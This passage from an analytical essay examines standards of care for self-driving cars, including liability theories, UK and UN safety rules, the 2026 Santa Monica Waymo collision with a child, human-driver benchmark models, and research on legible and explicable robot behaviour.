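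The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that this passenger did nothing different from any other user and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without making it fair for a bystander to bear the harm from the passenger's choice. His argument seems weaker if the passenger would otherwise have driven himself and put the sunbather at greater risk. Kauppinen would presumably answer that a careful human driver is also responsible for the risk she creates.

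Unavoidable crashes are rare, but the choice of speed in ordinary driving also divides gains and risks unequally. The passenger saves ten seconds by passing the parked cars quickly, while the child who might run out bears most of the risk. If Kauppinen is right about fairness, fast reactions justify less extra speed than Hand's test suggests. The gains and risks might even out for most passengers, since they are pedestrians on other days, but not for a child who never takes a robotaxi.

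Koopman and Widen raise the same concern about whole fleets. They cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

Kauppinen's view would be difficult to put into software. A car would have to tell reckless students from lost runners instantly. People do this imperfectly, and he thinks machines won't be able to do it soon. He takes this as a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles where they would interact with many people, but he accepts that we must weigh the unjust harm they might cause against the lower total risk.

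### The standards on offer

Regulators mainly decide which vehicles may use the road, rather than whether one manoeuvre was negligent. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with them than without them. The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

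The Act allows a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft sets the minimum at that level. The government argues that this is already better than average driving, that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it, and that a stricter one could delay the benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the level unambitious for such capable machines. Their objection has some force, because a machine can match a careful person and still skip an easy precaution.

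The draft lists ten principles about behaviour rather than a numerical target, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target. The third is that vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards, and the fifth is that they should behave in ways other road users understand. A safe but baffling manoeuvre could satisfy the third principle and violate the fifth. The government doesn't say which principle should come first, whereas the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their three rules.

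UN Regulation 157, which covers motorway driving, defines a careful human driver more precisely. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that it was the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems. The regulation includes two mathematical models of a careful driver, which sort situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the modelled driver would have avoided a crash, the automated system must avoid it too. In one of the models, the driver reacts when a quantity such as the time gap to another car, or the time left before a collision, crosses a threshold.

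The models of competent and careful human drivers used as benchmarks for automated driving systems may not represent such drivers very well. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) tested two models in simulations of near-crashes in which another car cut in. One generally responded later than human drivers had, while the other responded much earlier, in a way that was unlike human driving. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on which model is used.

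The regulation also sets minimum following distances, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the required gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. With the braking and acceleration figures used earlier, the RSS formula gives about 42 metres for a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and about 10 metres for a machine that responds in 0.2 seconds. Under the regulation, the machine must keep the 26.7-metre gap however quickly it responds. The longer gap takes up more road space, but other drivers can recognise it and an inspector can measure it.

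The newer UN regulation covers automated driving more broadly and again uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark. UN News reported its adoption in June 2026, though a notice from the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal that manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, with no method presumed better than another. This allows for new technology, but it also lets each manufacturer choose how to define the standard it is tested against.

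In 2021 De Freitas and colleagues proposed testing machines for common sense as part of a driving test. Examiners presume that a person who passes can handle situations the test left out, but that presumption is not yet justified for a machine. A common-sense test might catch a car that turns in front of a speeding driver. It could also penalise a safe manoeuvre just because no sensible person would attempt it, so the examiners would need to know what the machine can detect.

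Suppliers are probably strictly liable at present for harm their machines cause, which means they must pay even if they were careful. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott proposes that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, judged by what the machine did rather than how the supplier designed it. He wants the law to encourage automation that prevents accidents. A fleet record like Waymo's could help a supplier qualify, but a court would still have to examine the particular act.

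Abbott argues that once computers are safer than humans, courts should also judge humans against computers. He calls us all "hasty and awkward" by comparison, a phrase from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Nobody can react in 0.2 seconds, but a person could meet the standard by letting a machine drive, so the negligent choice would be to drive oneself. That would be a heavy burden for anyone who can't afford a machine or lives where none operates.

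*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) rejects comparing machines directly with people. A machine that predicts better than a person may be more culpable for a crash, but it may also be worse at understanding a cyclist who tries to make eye contact. The paper proposes that experts build a library of situations and decide what a reasonable automated car would do in each. It would then apply Hand's formula, treating harm as foreseeable when the burden of avoiding it is less than the expected loss.

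In one example, a child follows a ball into the road in front of a speeding car on a quiet street, and in another, in front of a car obeying the speed limit on a busy highway.

| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Expected loss from not stopping | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The burden on the highway is so high because traffic behind might hit the car and kill its passengers. But "unforeseeable" is a strange word for this result, since the formula shows only that stopping would do more harm than continuing. Kraus and colleagues value a death at 1,869,000, slightly less than the burden, so the child's death would count as unforeseeable even if the car were certain to cause it.

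The result also depends on when the calculation starts. The figures for the quiet street come from three seconds before the collision. A second earlier, the car predicts no accident, so the expected loss is only 7,100 and the death counts as unforeseeable. Yet the car was already speeding, and slowing down then might have saved the child. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the starting moment is an unsolved problem.

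Koopman and Widen don't think any single standard is enough. They want an automated car to be at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently. It should also follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators about specific features, and address ethical concerns such as fairness between groups.

Koopman and Widen argue that nobody can measure early on how many lives a car saves. They are replying to the objection that a car could fail one of these requirements and still save lives, so insisting on all of them would lead to more deaths. They put American road deaths at about one per 74 million miles, a lower rate than the figure Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use. At Koopman and Widen's rate, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about an even chance of covering the 50 million miles in the IIHS study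 without killing anyone.

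## The Santa Monica robotaxi collision of January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The company said a fully attentive person would have hit her much harder. Critics said a careful person would have been driving differently before she appeared. Both could be right, because a driver can react well to a hazard without having approached a risky place carefully.

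### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is a preliminary report, which may still change, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, in front of the school, and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars in the opposite lane were queueing for the stop sign at the corner.

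The girl got out of the fifth car by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She crossed quickly between the fifth car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Suburban, a large SUV, stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

She was crossing from the Waymo's left to its right, so she was most of the way across its front when it reached her. If it had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her even without stopping.

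The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. The car hit her at 17 mph, which was 8 mph under the limit there and 2 mph over the limit it had just left. It may not have broken the lower limit, since a car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph by speeding up gently. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone.

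Early reports differ on some details. Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026) reports that Santa Monica police said the girl was not injured. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, described a queue at a stop sign. A double-parked car outside a school is a stronger sign that a child may be getting out than a car waiting at a stop sign. But NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so there were plenty of signs that a child might be near the road under either description.

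NHTSA opened that investigation, PE26001, on 28 January, and it covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's page still carried only the preliminary account in September 2026, and a Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation without giving an outcome. The report is mainly about a newer inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. That inquiry is weak evidence about this collision, because stopping for a school bus is an explicit rule, while slowing down beside a queue is a matter of judgement.

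### Waymo's defence and the replies

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its "peer-reviewed model," Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

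A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the figures are right, the quick braking may have spared the girl a serious injury. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but has not published a contact speed. The 6 mph figure comes from Waymo, which also gave it in its crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026). The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model, and the company's post does not name the model or show the calculation.

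Philip Koopman, whose work with Widen on negligent driving is discussed earlier, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful and competent driver would never have needed the panic stop, because they would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Young drivers also have less experience, so his comparison shows only that other factors can outweigh reflexes.

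His suggestion about the route is less convincing here. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and had to leave by some street. It could have turned another way, or stopped a block short and let the passenger walk, but it would have had to decide to do either before the queue was in view.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wanted Waymo to release its video because she was interested in what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the car. If the Waymo's cameras caught a car door opening, or a child's head above a bonnet, the hazard was detectable before the girl stepped into the lane, and the Waymo's response time should count from then.

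Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco who studies self-driving cars in cities, defended the car. He told KQED (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*) that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an ordinary driver would have done better, but not to Koopman, who was comparing the car with a careful driver.

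### How much the quick reactions were worth

A rough, illustrative calculation can compare the effects of the car's reaction and its approach speed. It assumes that the car braked at a constant rate, hit the girl at exactly 6 mph, and would have started braking at the same point on the road at any speed.

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the girl, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her. The Waymo was therefore going about 1 mph too fast to avoid touching her. This calculation doesn't require knowing how hard the Waymo braked.

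The human in Waymo's model hit her at 14 mph and so lost only 17² − 14² = 93 over the same stretch. Suppose this driver also approached at 17 mph, braked as hard as the car, and simply started later. At 17 mph, the delay cost 253 − 93 = 160. At a lower speed *u* the driver would cover less road during the delay, which would then cost 160*u*/17. The contact speed *w* is given by

*w*² = *u*² − 253 + 160*u*/17.

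The modelled human would have matched the Waymo's 6 mph contact speed by approaching at about 12.9 mph (*w* = 6, *u* = 12.9), and would have stopped in time from about 11.9 mph (*w* = 0, *u* = 11.9). The Waymo's quicker reactions let it approach about 4 mph faster than the modelled human for the same contact speed.

| Approach speed | Waymo's contact speed | Modelled human's contact speed |
|---|---|---|
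| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | 2 mph |

At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the Waymo would have stopped before hitting the girl, while the modelled human would still have hit her at about 11 mph. Its quick reactions help most in this case, since they would have prevented the collision. But at 25 mph, which was still legal, the Waymo would have hit her at about 19 mph, harder than the modelled human would have from 17 mph, so a fairly small difference in speed can cancel the benefit of quicker reactions.

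The same arithmetic suggests that the hypothetical human driver in Waymo's comparison reacts quickly. If the car and the human both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the rate used in earlier examples, the human starts braking only about a third of a second after the car. A driver who reacted more than about 0.55 seconds later than the car would have hit the girl before braking at all. If so, Waymo did not make its car look better by comparing it with a slow driver, though the comparison could still be unfair in other ways.

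We can only calculate the 15.9 mph afterwards, because it depends on where the girl appeared. If she had come out one metre closer, the car could have stopped in time only from about 14 mph or less, and at 17 mph it would have hit her at almost 10 mph. A driver choosing a speed beside that queue has to allow for all the places where a child might step out. So the calculation can't show that 17 mph was careless or that 15.9 mph would have been careful.

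It also keeps the car in the same place when the girl appears. A car that had driven more slowly all the way from the corner would have been further back, and a faster one might already have passed her. A driver deserves no credit for being somewhere else when a child runs out, because that is luck.

### The attentive driver who doesn't exist

At least two of Waymo's models could be described as an attentive human. The older one is NIEON (a non-impaired human with eyes on the conflict). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains why the company built it. Waymo had simulated its software in real crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reported that the software avoided or softened all of them except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. But some of the drivers in the real crashes may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted. NIEON represents a driver who is always sober, alert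 and attentive, and Waymo admits that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population".

The software had a smaller advantage over NIEON. In 16 simulated conflicts started by other road users, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. It assumes that drivers expect a scene to unfold in the usual way and react once events have contradicted that expectation strongly enough, so reaction time is not fixed. Its developers fitted the timing to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Timing begins when the driver is surprised, so the model takes the driver's speed at that moment as given.

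The newer model is the Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published the research behind it in Nature Communications in June 2026. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. The model comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience on which living things act so as to keep surprise low. "Surprise" here covers unwelcome events as well as unlikely ones, so a driver who expects and prefers not to crash acts to make that come true. The model repeats four steps many times during a conflict:

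1. It estimates the distance and speed of another vehicle from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is changing. Changes below a threshold go unnoticed, which delays the reaction to a distant car that brakes.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that respect traffic norms, such as staying in lane. Once the vehicle breaks a norm, the model takes further violations more seriously.
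3. It scores how badly the current plan is likely to turn out and adds up these scores over time. It keeps the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
4. It then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected surprise. In practice, this means weighing a preferred speed, a safe margin and smooth control against the chance and severity of a crash. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

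Steps 1 and 3 explain why the modelled driver reacts late, and step 4 explains how the driver then responds. According to Waymo, step 4 is the main advance on NIEON, because the new model covers the whole response, including whether to brake, swerve or do both. The new model also runs automatically, without people labelling each case.

Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three conflicts between vehicles. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and they compared the model with published response times and recordings of real driving. In the second, an oncoming car cuts across the lane, and they compared the model with a British driving-simulator study. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in these two conflicts, then kept the same settings for a third, taken from a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turns into the driver's path without giving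 way. The third test is the most informative because its data were not used to tune the model, and Schumann and colleagues report that the model's predictions closely matched how people behaved.

None of the three included a pedestrian. Success with cars is some reason to expect success with children, but the first step relies on watching something grow larger, and a child behind an SUV can't be seen until she steps out.

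### Which model gave 14 mph

The 14 mph figure probably came from NIEON rather than the Reference Driver. In January 2026 Waymo described the model it used as peer-reviewed, but Nature Communications did not accept the paper on the Reference Driver until 6 May. The phrase "fully attentive human driver" is also close to how Waymo had described NIEON since 2022.

This isn't certain, because Waymo hasn't said which model it used. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) had already circulated a preprint of the newer model, so Waymo could have run the model in January, although it could not yet have called that paper peer-reviewed. Waymo also mentions an earlier active-inference model of how drivers adapt their behaviour, which could fit the description.

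The uncertainty matters less than it might, because published evidence hasn't shown that either NIEON or the Reference Driver chooses a careful speed before a hazard appears. NIEON covers the reaction to a hazard. In tests of the Reference Driver, the researchers set the speed at which each conflict began. When the car ahead was going to brake, for example, they started both vehicles at the same speed and varied it from run to run.

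Waymo says the Reference Driver can also model proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. This claim has some support, because the model favours a safe margin and active inference gives a driver a reason to seek information, which might include slowing down to see round an obstacle. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier work by Engström and others that applied active inference to situations where the driver's view is blocked. But they expected information-seeking to matter little in their own three conflicts, since the driver could do little to reduce the uncertainty. Their results are therefore poor evidence about whether the model would have slowed beside the queue.

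The model's initial assumption that other road users will behave properly could also cause trouble. A driver who expects children outside a school to stay on the pavement will be surprised when one doesn't, and Koopman argues that a careful driver wouldn't expect that. Somebody would have to add this caution about children to the model.

Predicting what people do is also different from saying what they should do. Schumann and colleagues fitted their model to the behaviour of ordinary drivers and participants in simulators, but Waymo presents it as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver. Attentive people may often react the way careful people would, because nobody can do much to change how fast their reflexes are. Drivers choose their speed, however, so a perfect model of how fast people drive past schools would reproduce their bad habits.

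### What appropriate caution would require

However well the car braked, NHTSA wants to know whether it "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given how close it was to a school during drop-off and the presence of young pedestrians. The agency also expects its investigation to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they obey the speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

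The defence in the previous section was that the car's risk was no greater than a careful person's. To support that here, a comparison would have to start at the corner of Pearl Street, not when the girl appeared, and let the modelled driver choose a speed.

Hindsight can mislead critics too, since everyone judging this car knows that a child ran out. But the school, the time of day, the queue, the crossing guard and the other children were all there beforehand. We can ask, without referring to the girl, how fast a careful driver would go in those conditions. We would ask the same about a human driver, so the question doesn't place a special burden on machines.

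Hand's test gives a rough answer, again with invented figures. Suppose the queue was 35 metres long. Passing it at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about two seconds longer, which costs 10 cents at the earlier rate of 5 cents a second. If a serious injury costs $5 million, slowing down is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of one by more than 1 in 50 million. The machine in the parked-car example had a 1 in 20 million chance of hitting a child on each pass, and the chance beside a school at drop-off is surely higher. Slowing to 12 mph also halves the car's kinetic energy. Slowing down was therefore probably justified, even for a machine with excellent reactions. The earlier machine could justify keeping its speed because slowing down would have added ten seconds to its trip, rather than the two seconds here.

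That favours Koopman, but only if the car hadn't already been cautious. At 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, it may have slowed down because its software had detected the queue and the children, in which case its approach was careful but slightly too fast for this child. Or it may have just left the 15 mph zone and been speeding up towards 25. Its approach would then have been careless, and the girl was lucky not to appear a few seconds later, when the car would have been going faster. An onlooker would see the same 17 mph in both cases.

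Waymo's records should show which it was. NHTSA asked the company for video from the 30 seconds before the collision, combined with the car's speed, acceleration, planned path and predictions about other road users. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to the collision and how the software recognises school zones, children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but omits the answers.

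Even the full records wouldn't be enough to determine how fast a careful person would have driven. Footage from the school's camera on other mornings might help a little by showing how fast people drive along 24th Street at half past eight. But if Riggs is right about school zones, many of them drive too fast, and a regulator would still have to decide which of them count as careful.

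## Choosing the action people can follow over the better one

If people are likely to mistake a machine's best action for carelessness, its designers can have it do something people expect instead. The substitute usually takes longer or costs more, and may even be less safe. To judge whether it is worth these drawbacks, we first need to know what makes an action easy to follow.

### Predictable and legible motion

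*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible, in the narrower sense used in robotics, if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can tell the goal early but would not have expected that path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting, which we make legible for other people, although a friend who opened our diary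 would expect our usual scrawl.

Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Let *C* be the cost of the path so far, from the start *S* to the current position *Q*, and let *V*(*x*) be the lowest possible cost of reaching a particular goal from *x*. The observer's probability for that goal is then proportional to

prior probability × exp(*V*(*S*) − *C* − *V*(*Q*)).

The exponent is minus the size of the detour, so a goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a roundabout way to reach it. In an invented example, a straight reach is no detour for the right-hand bottle and a detour of 0.2 for the other. An observer who initially thought both bottles equally likely would give the right-hand bottle a probability of 55%. The robot swings to the right to reveal its goal, which makes its path less efficient. If the swing is a detour of 0.5 for the right-hand bottle and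 2 for the other, the probability rises to 82%.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

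Other viewers imagined the path they expected before watching, then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the point and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people what they expected from HERB and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big to reach straight in without knocking over the other bottle, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. People don't share a clear expectation of how an unfamiliar machine will move, so its designers may have no definite motion to imitate.

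Revealing the goal can also conflict with caution. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to their model, the legible path passed closer to it than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion made people feel safer and trust robots more. So people could feel safer about a robot that leaves less room for error.

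Exaggerating the motion also helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that legibility increased until the path became too surprising. Beyond that limit, viewers were much less confident that they knew the robot's goal. They may suspect that it is malfunctioning or doing something else.

### Explicable plans

A robot that fetches things has to choose a sequence of actions, or a plan. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University calls a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expected, given their beliefs about the machine. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator, the only one of the three actions that doesn't make sense.

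An explicable plan needn't be predictable. If a robot can take either of two equally short routes around a table, both make sense to someone watching, but she can't tell in advance which one it will take.

The group often measures the gap between a plan and the observer's expectations by cost, a common choice according to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021). The formula is

inexplicability = *C*ₕ(π) − *C*ₕ(π*),

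where π is the robot's plan, *C*ₕ is what a plan costs in the observer's model of the robot, and π* is the cheapest plan in that model. A plan scores zero if it looks like the best one available. The formula uses the observer's beliefs even when they are wrong, just as the onlooker at the parked cars put his own probability of a collision into Hand's test.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To take a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, so the tuck looks to her like a wasted step. If every action counts as 1, the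 robot's plan totals 4 in her model and the plan she expects totals 3, so the inexplicability is 1.

Fetch might fall over if it followed the plan the observer expects, but it can correct her model. The shortest sufficient explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she knows this, the four-step plan is the most efficient one she can think of.

This explanation leaves out the torso. Suppose she later learns that the robot must also crouch before moving, but not that tucking the arm makes it crouch. The plan will then seem bound to fail. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it in this way. A monotonic explanation may have to be longer, so a robot that explains as little as possible can leave the observer with an explanation that a later correction could undo.

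### What a unit of surprise is worth

Sreedharan and colleagues choose between conforming and explaining by adding up the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating and a penalty for any remaining surprise, each with its own weight. Suppose a robot's best plan costs it 10, and the plan the observer expects would cost it 14. In the observer's model, the best plan costs 5 more than the expected one, which counts as 5 units of surprise. Explaining the best plan costs 2 and removes all of the surprise. If each unit of surprise has a weight of *w* and the other weights are 1, the total is 10 + 5*w* for the best plan without an explanation, 12 for the best plan with one, and 14 for the expected plan.

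| Choice | Cost of plan | Cost of explaining | Penalty for surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, unexplained | 10 | 0 | 5*w* | 10 + 5*w* |
| Expected plan | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Best plan, explained | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The expected plan is better than the unexplained best plan when 10 + 5*w* is more than 14, or when *w* is above 0.8. Explaining is better than leaving the best plan unexplained when *w* is above 0.4, and it is always better than the expected plan here, since 12 is less than 14.

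That depends heavily on the explanation working. If it removes only half of the surprise, the explained plan has a cost of 12 + 2.5*w*. Saying nothing then has the lowest cost when the weight is below 0.8, and doing what the observer expected has the lowest cost when it is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, all three choices have a cost of 14. In this example, explaining is worth considering only if it removes more than half of the surprise. The example doesn't show whether explanations really change people's minds.

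The weight also depends on where the machine is working. If nobody can be hurt, surprise may only irritate someone briefly. On a road, it may make another driver swerve. Explaining is also harder there, because the machine meets a different stranger every few seconds. A robot that works with the same person every day can explain once and use its better plan from then on. After ten repetitions, the total plan cost is 102 for the explained plan and 140 for the expected one.

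Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, tested the trade-off in a simulated search of a damaged building. Only the robot knew which passages the damage had blocked or opened. The robot could take its best route and explain the changes, clear some rubble to follow a route closer to the one the commander expected, or compromise. Twenty-seven people playing the commander looked at routes on an outdated map, judged whether each was the best available, and could ask for an explanation.

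| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected plan | 16 | 0 |

On average, the plan the commander expected had almost three times the cost of the robot's best plan. Explaining a single fact removed most of the extra cost. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different numbers of cases.

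Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The scoring may be part of the reason, since participants lost five points for a request and 20 for a wrong answer. But the requests also show that people don't always recognise the best plan, even when they have all the relevant facts.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most of this research assumes that the observer reasons perfectly, which is a serious limitation when a machine's advantage is calculation. Anyone watching AlphaGo knew the rules, the position and the goal, so if move 37 really was the best move, its inexplicability under the cost formula was zero. Yet it baffled professionals. The robot can tell someone in a sentence that a passage is blocked, but no machine can explain several thousand lines of Go that briefly.

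### Advice that pilots will follow

The F-16's ground-collision system takes the controls, so it doesn't depend on the pilot to act. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems normally give advice, which only works if the crew follows it. In July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, Germany, when one such system, TCAS, told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

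Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they described how aircraft tend to move and how pilots tend to respond, put a cost on each undesirable event, and had a computer calculate the best advice for every situation in advance. The expected cost of giving advice *a* in situation *s* is

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *J*(*s*′, *a*′).

The first term is the immediate cost of the advice. The sum covers the situations *s*′ that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, with the system giving the lowest-cost advice *a*′ in each. In flight, the system looks up the costs in a table and picks the advice with the lowest one.

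If only near-collisions carried a penalty, the system would alert a crew whenever this reduced the risk at all. It might tell them to climb and then to descend a few seconds later, because a new measurement had slightly shifted the odds. Each piece of advice would be the best available, but pilots might think the system was broken. The engineers therefore also penalized any alert, reversing earlier advice, demanding a steeper climb or descent, and sending one aircraft through the other's altitude.

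In the model, these extra costs can't reduce the risk of collision and may increase it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a near-collision has a cost of 1, and that an alert would cut its probability from 0.6% to 0.1% in each of 10,000 mild encounters and from 20% to 1% in each of 1,000 serious ones. If an alert has a cost of 0.001, the system alerts the crew in all 11,000 encounters and 20 near-collisions remain. If an alert has a cost of 0.01, the system doesn't alert the crew in the mild encounters, where the benefit is only 0.005. That means 10,000 fewer alerts, but 70 near-collisions remain, 50 more than before.

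That calculation assumes pilots follow every alert, but they may start to ignore a system that keeps interrupting them. If they ignore a share *q* of the noisier system's alerts, 20 + 240*q* near-collisions remain. If *q* is above about 21%, the quieter system is safer, as long as pilots still follow its alerts. Safety is therefore one reason to choose advice that pilots accept.

In simulations by its developers, ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. On that evidence, the adjustments gave up some of the possible improvement but did not make ACAS X worse than TCAS. But the simulations depend on assumptions about how pilots respond, and pilots' trust is one of the harder things to simulate.

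### Cautious driving can be hard to follow

Crash reports on Waymo's cars suggest that a cautious machine isn't necessarily easy to follow. In the review mentioned earlier, Understanding AI sorted 78 serious crashes as follows.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
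| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The 48 rear-end crashes don't show that Waymo's cars brake in ways that confuse other drivers. In 24 of them, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where drivers expect cars to stop. In another 13 it was moving, and in six it was yielding. IIHS found that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars less often than human-driven ones, so rear-end crashes may make up most of Waymo's total because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds.

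A handful of individual cases provide better evidence. One Waymo stopped for what it classed as a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed, and another car hit it from behind. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle rear-ended it, possibly because it braked suddenly. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist crossing against a red light. The cyclist ran into the side of the car, but might have missed it if the car had kept moving.

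Caution can also be wrong after a collision. A teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A driverless Cruise car had made the opposite mistake in San Francisco in 2023, when it pulled over after a crash and dragged a woman about 20 feet. A rule to stay put after a crash would have helped her but not the teenager. In both cases, bystanders could see what the car needed to do.

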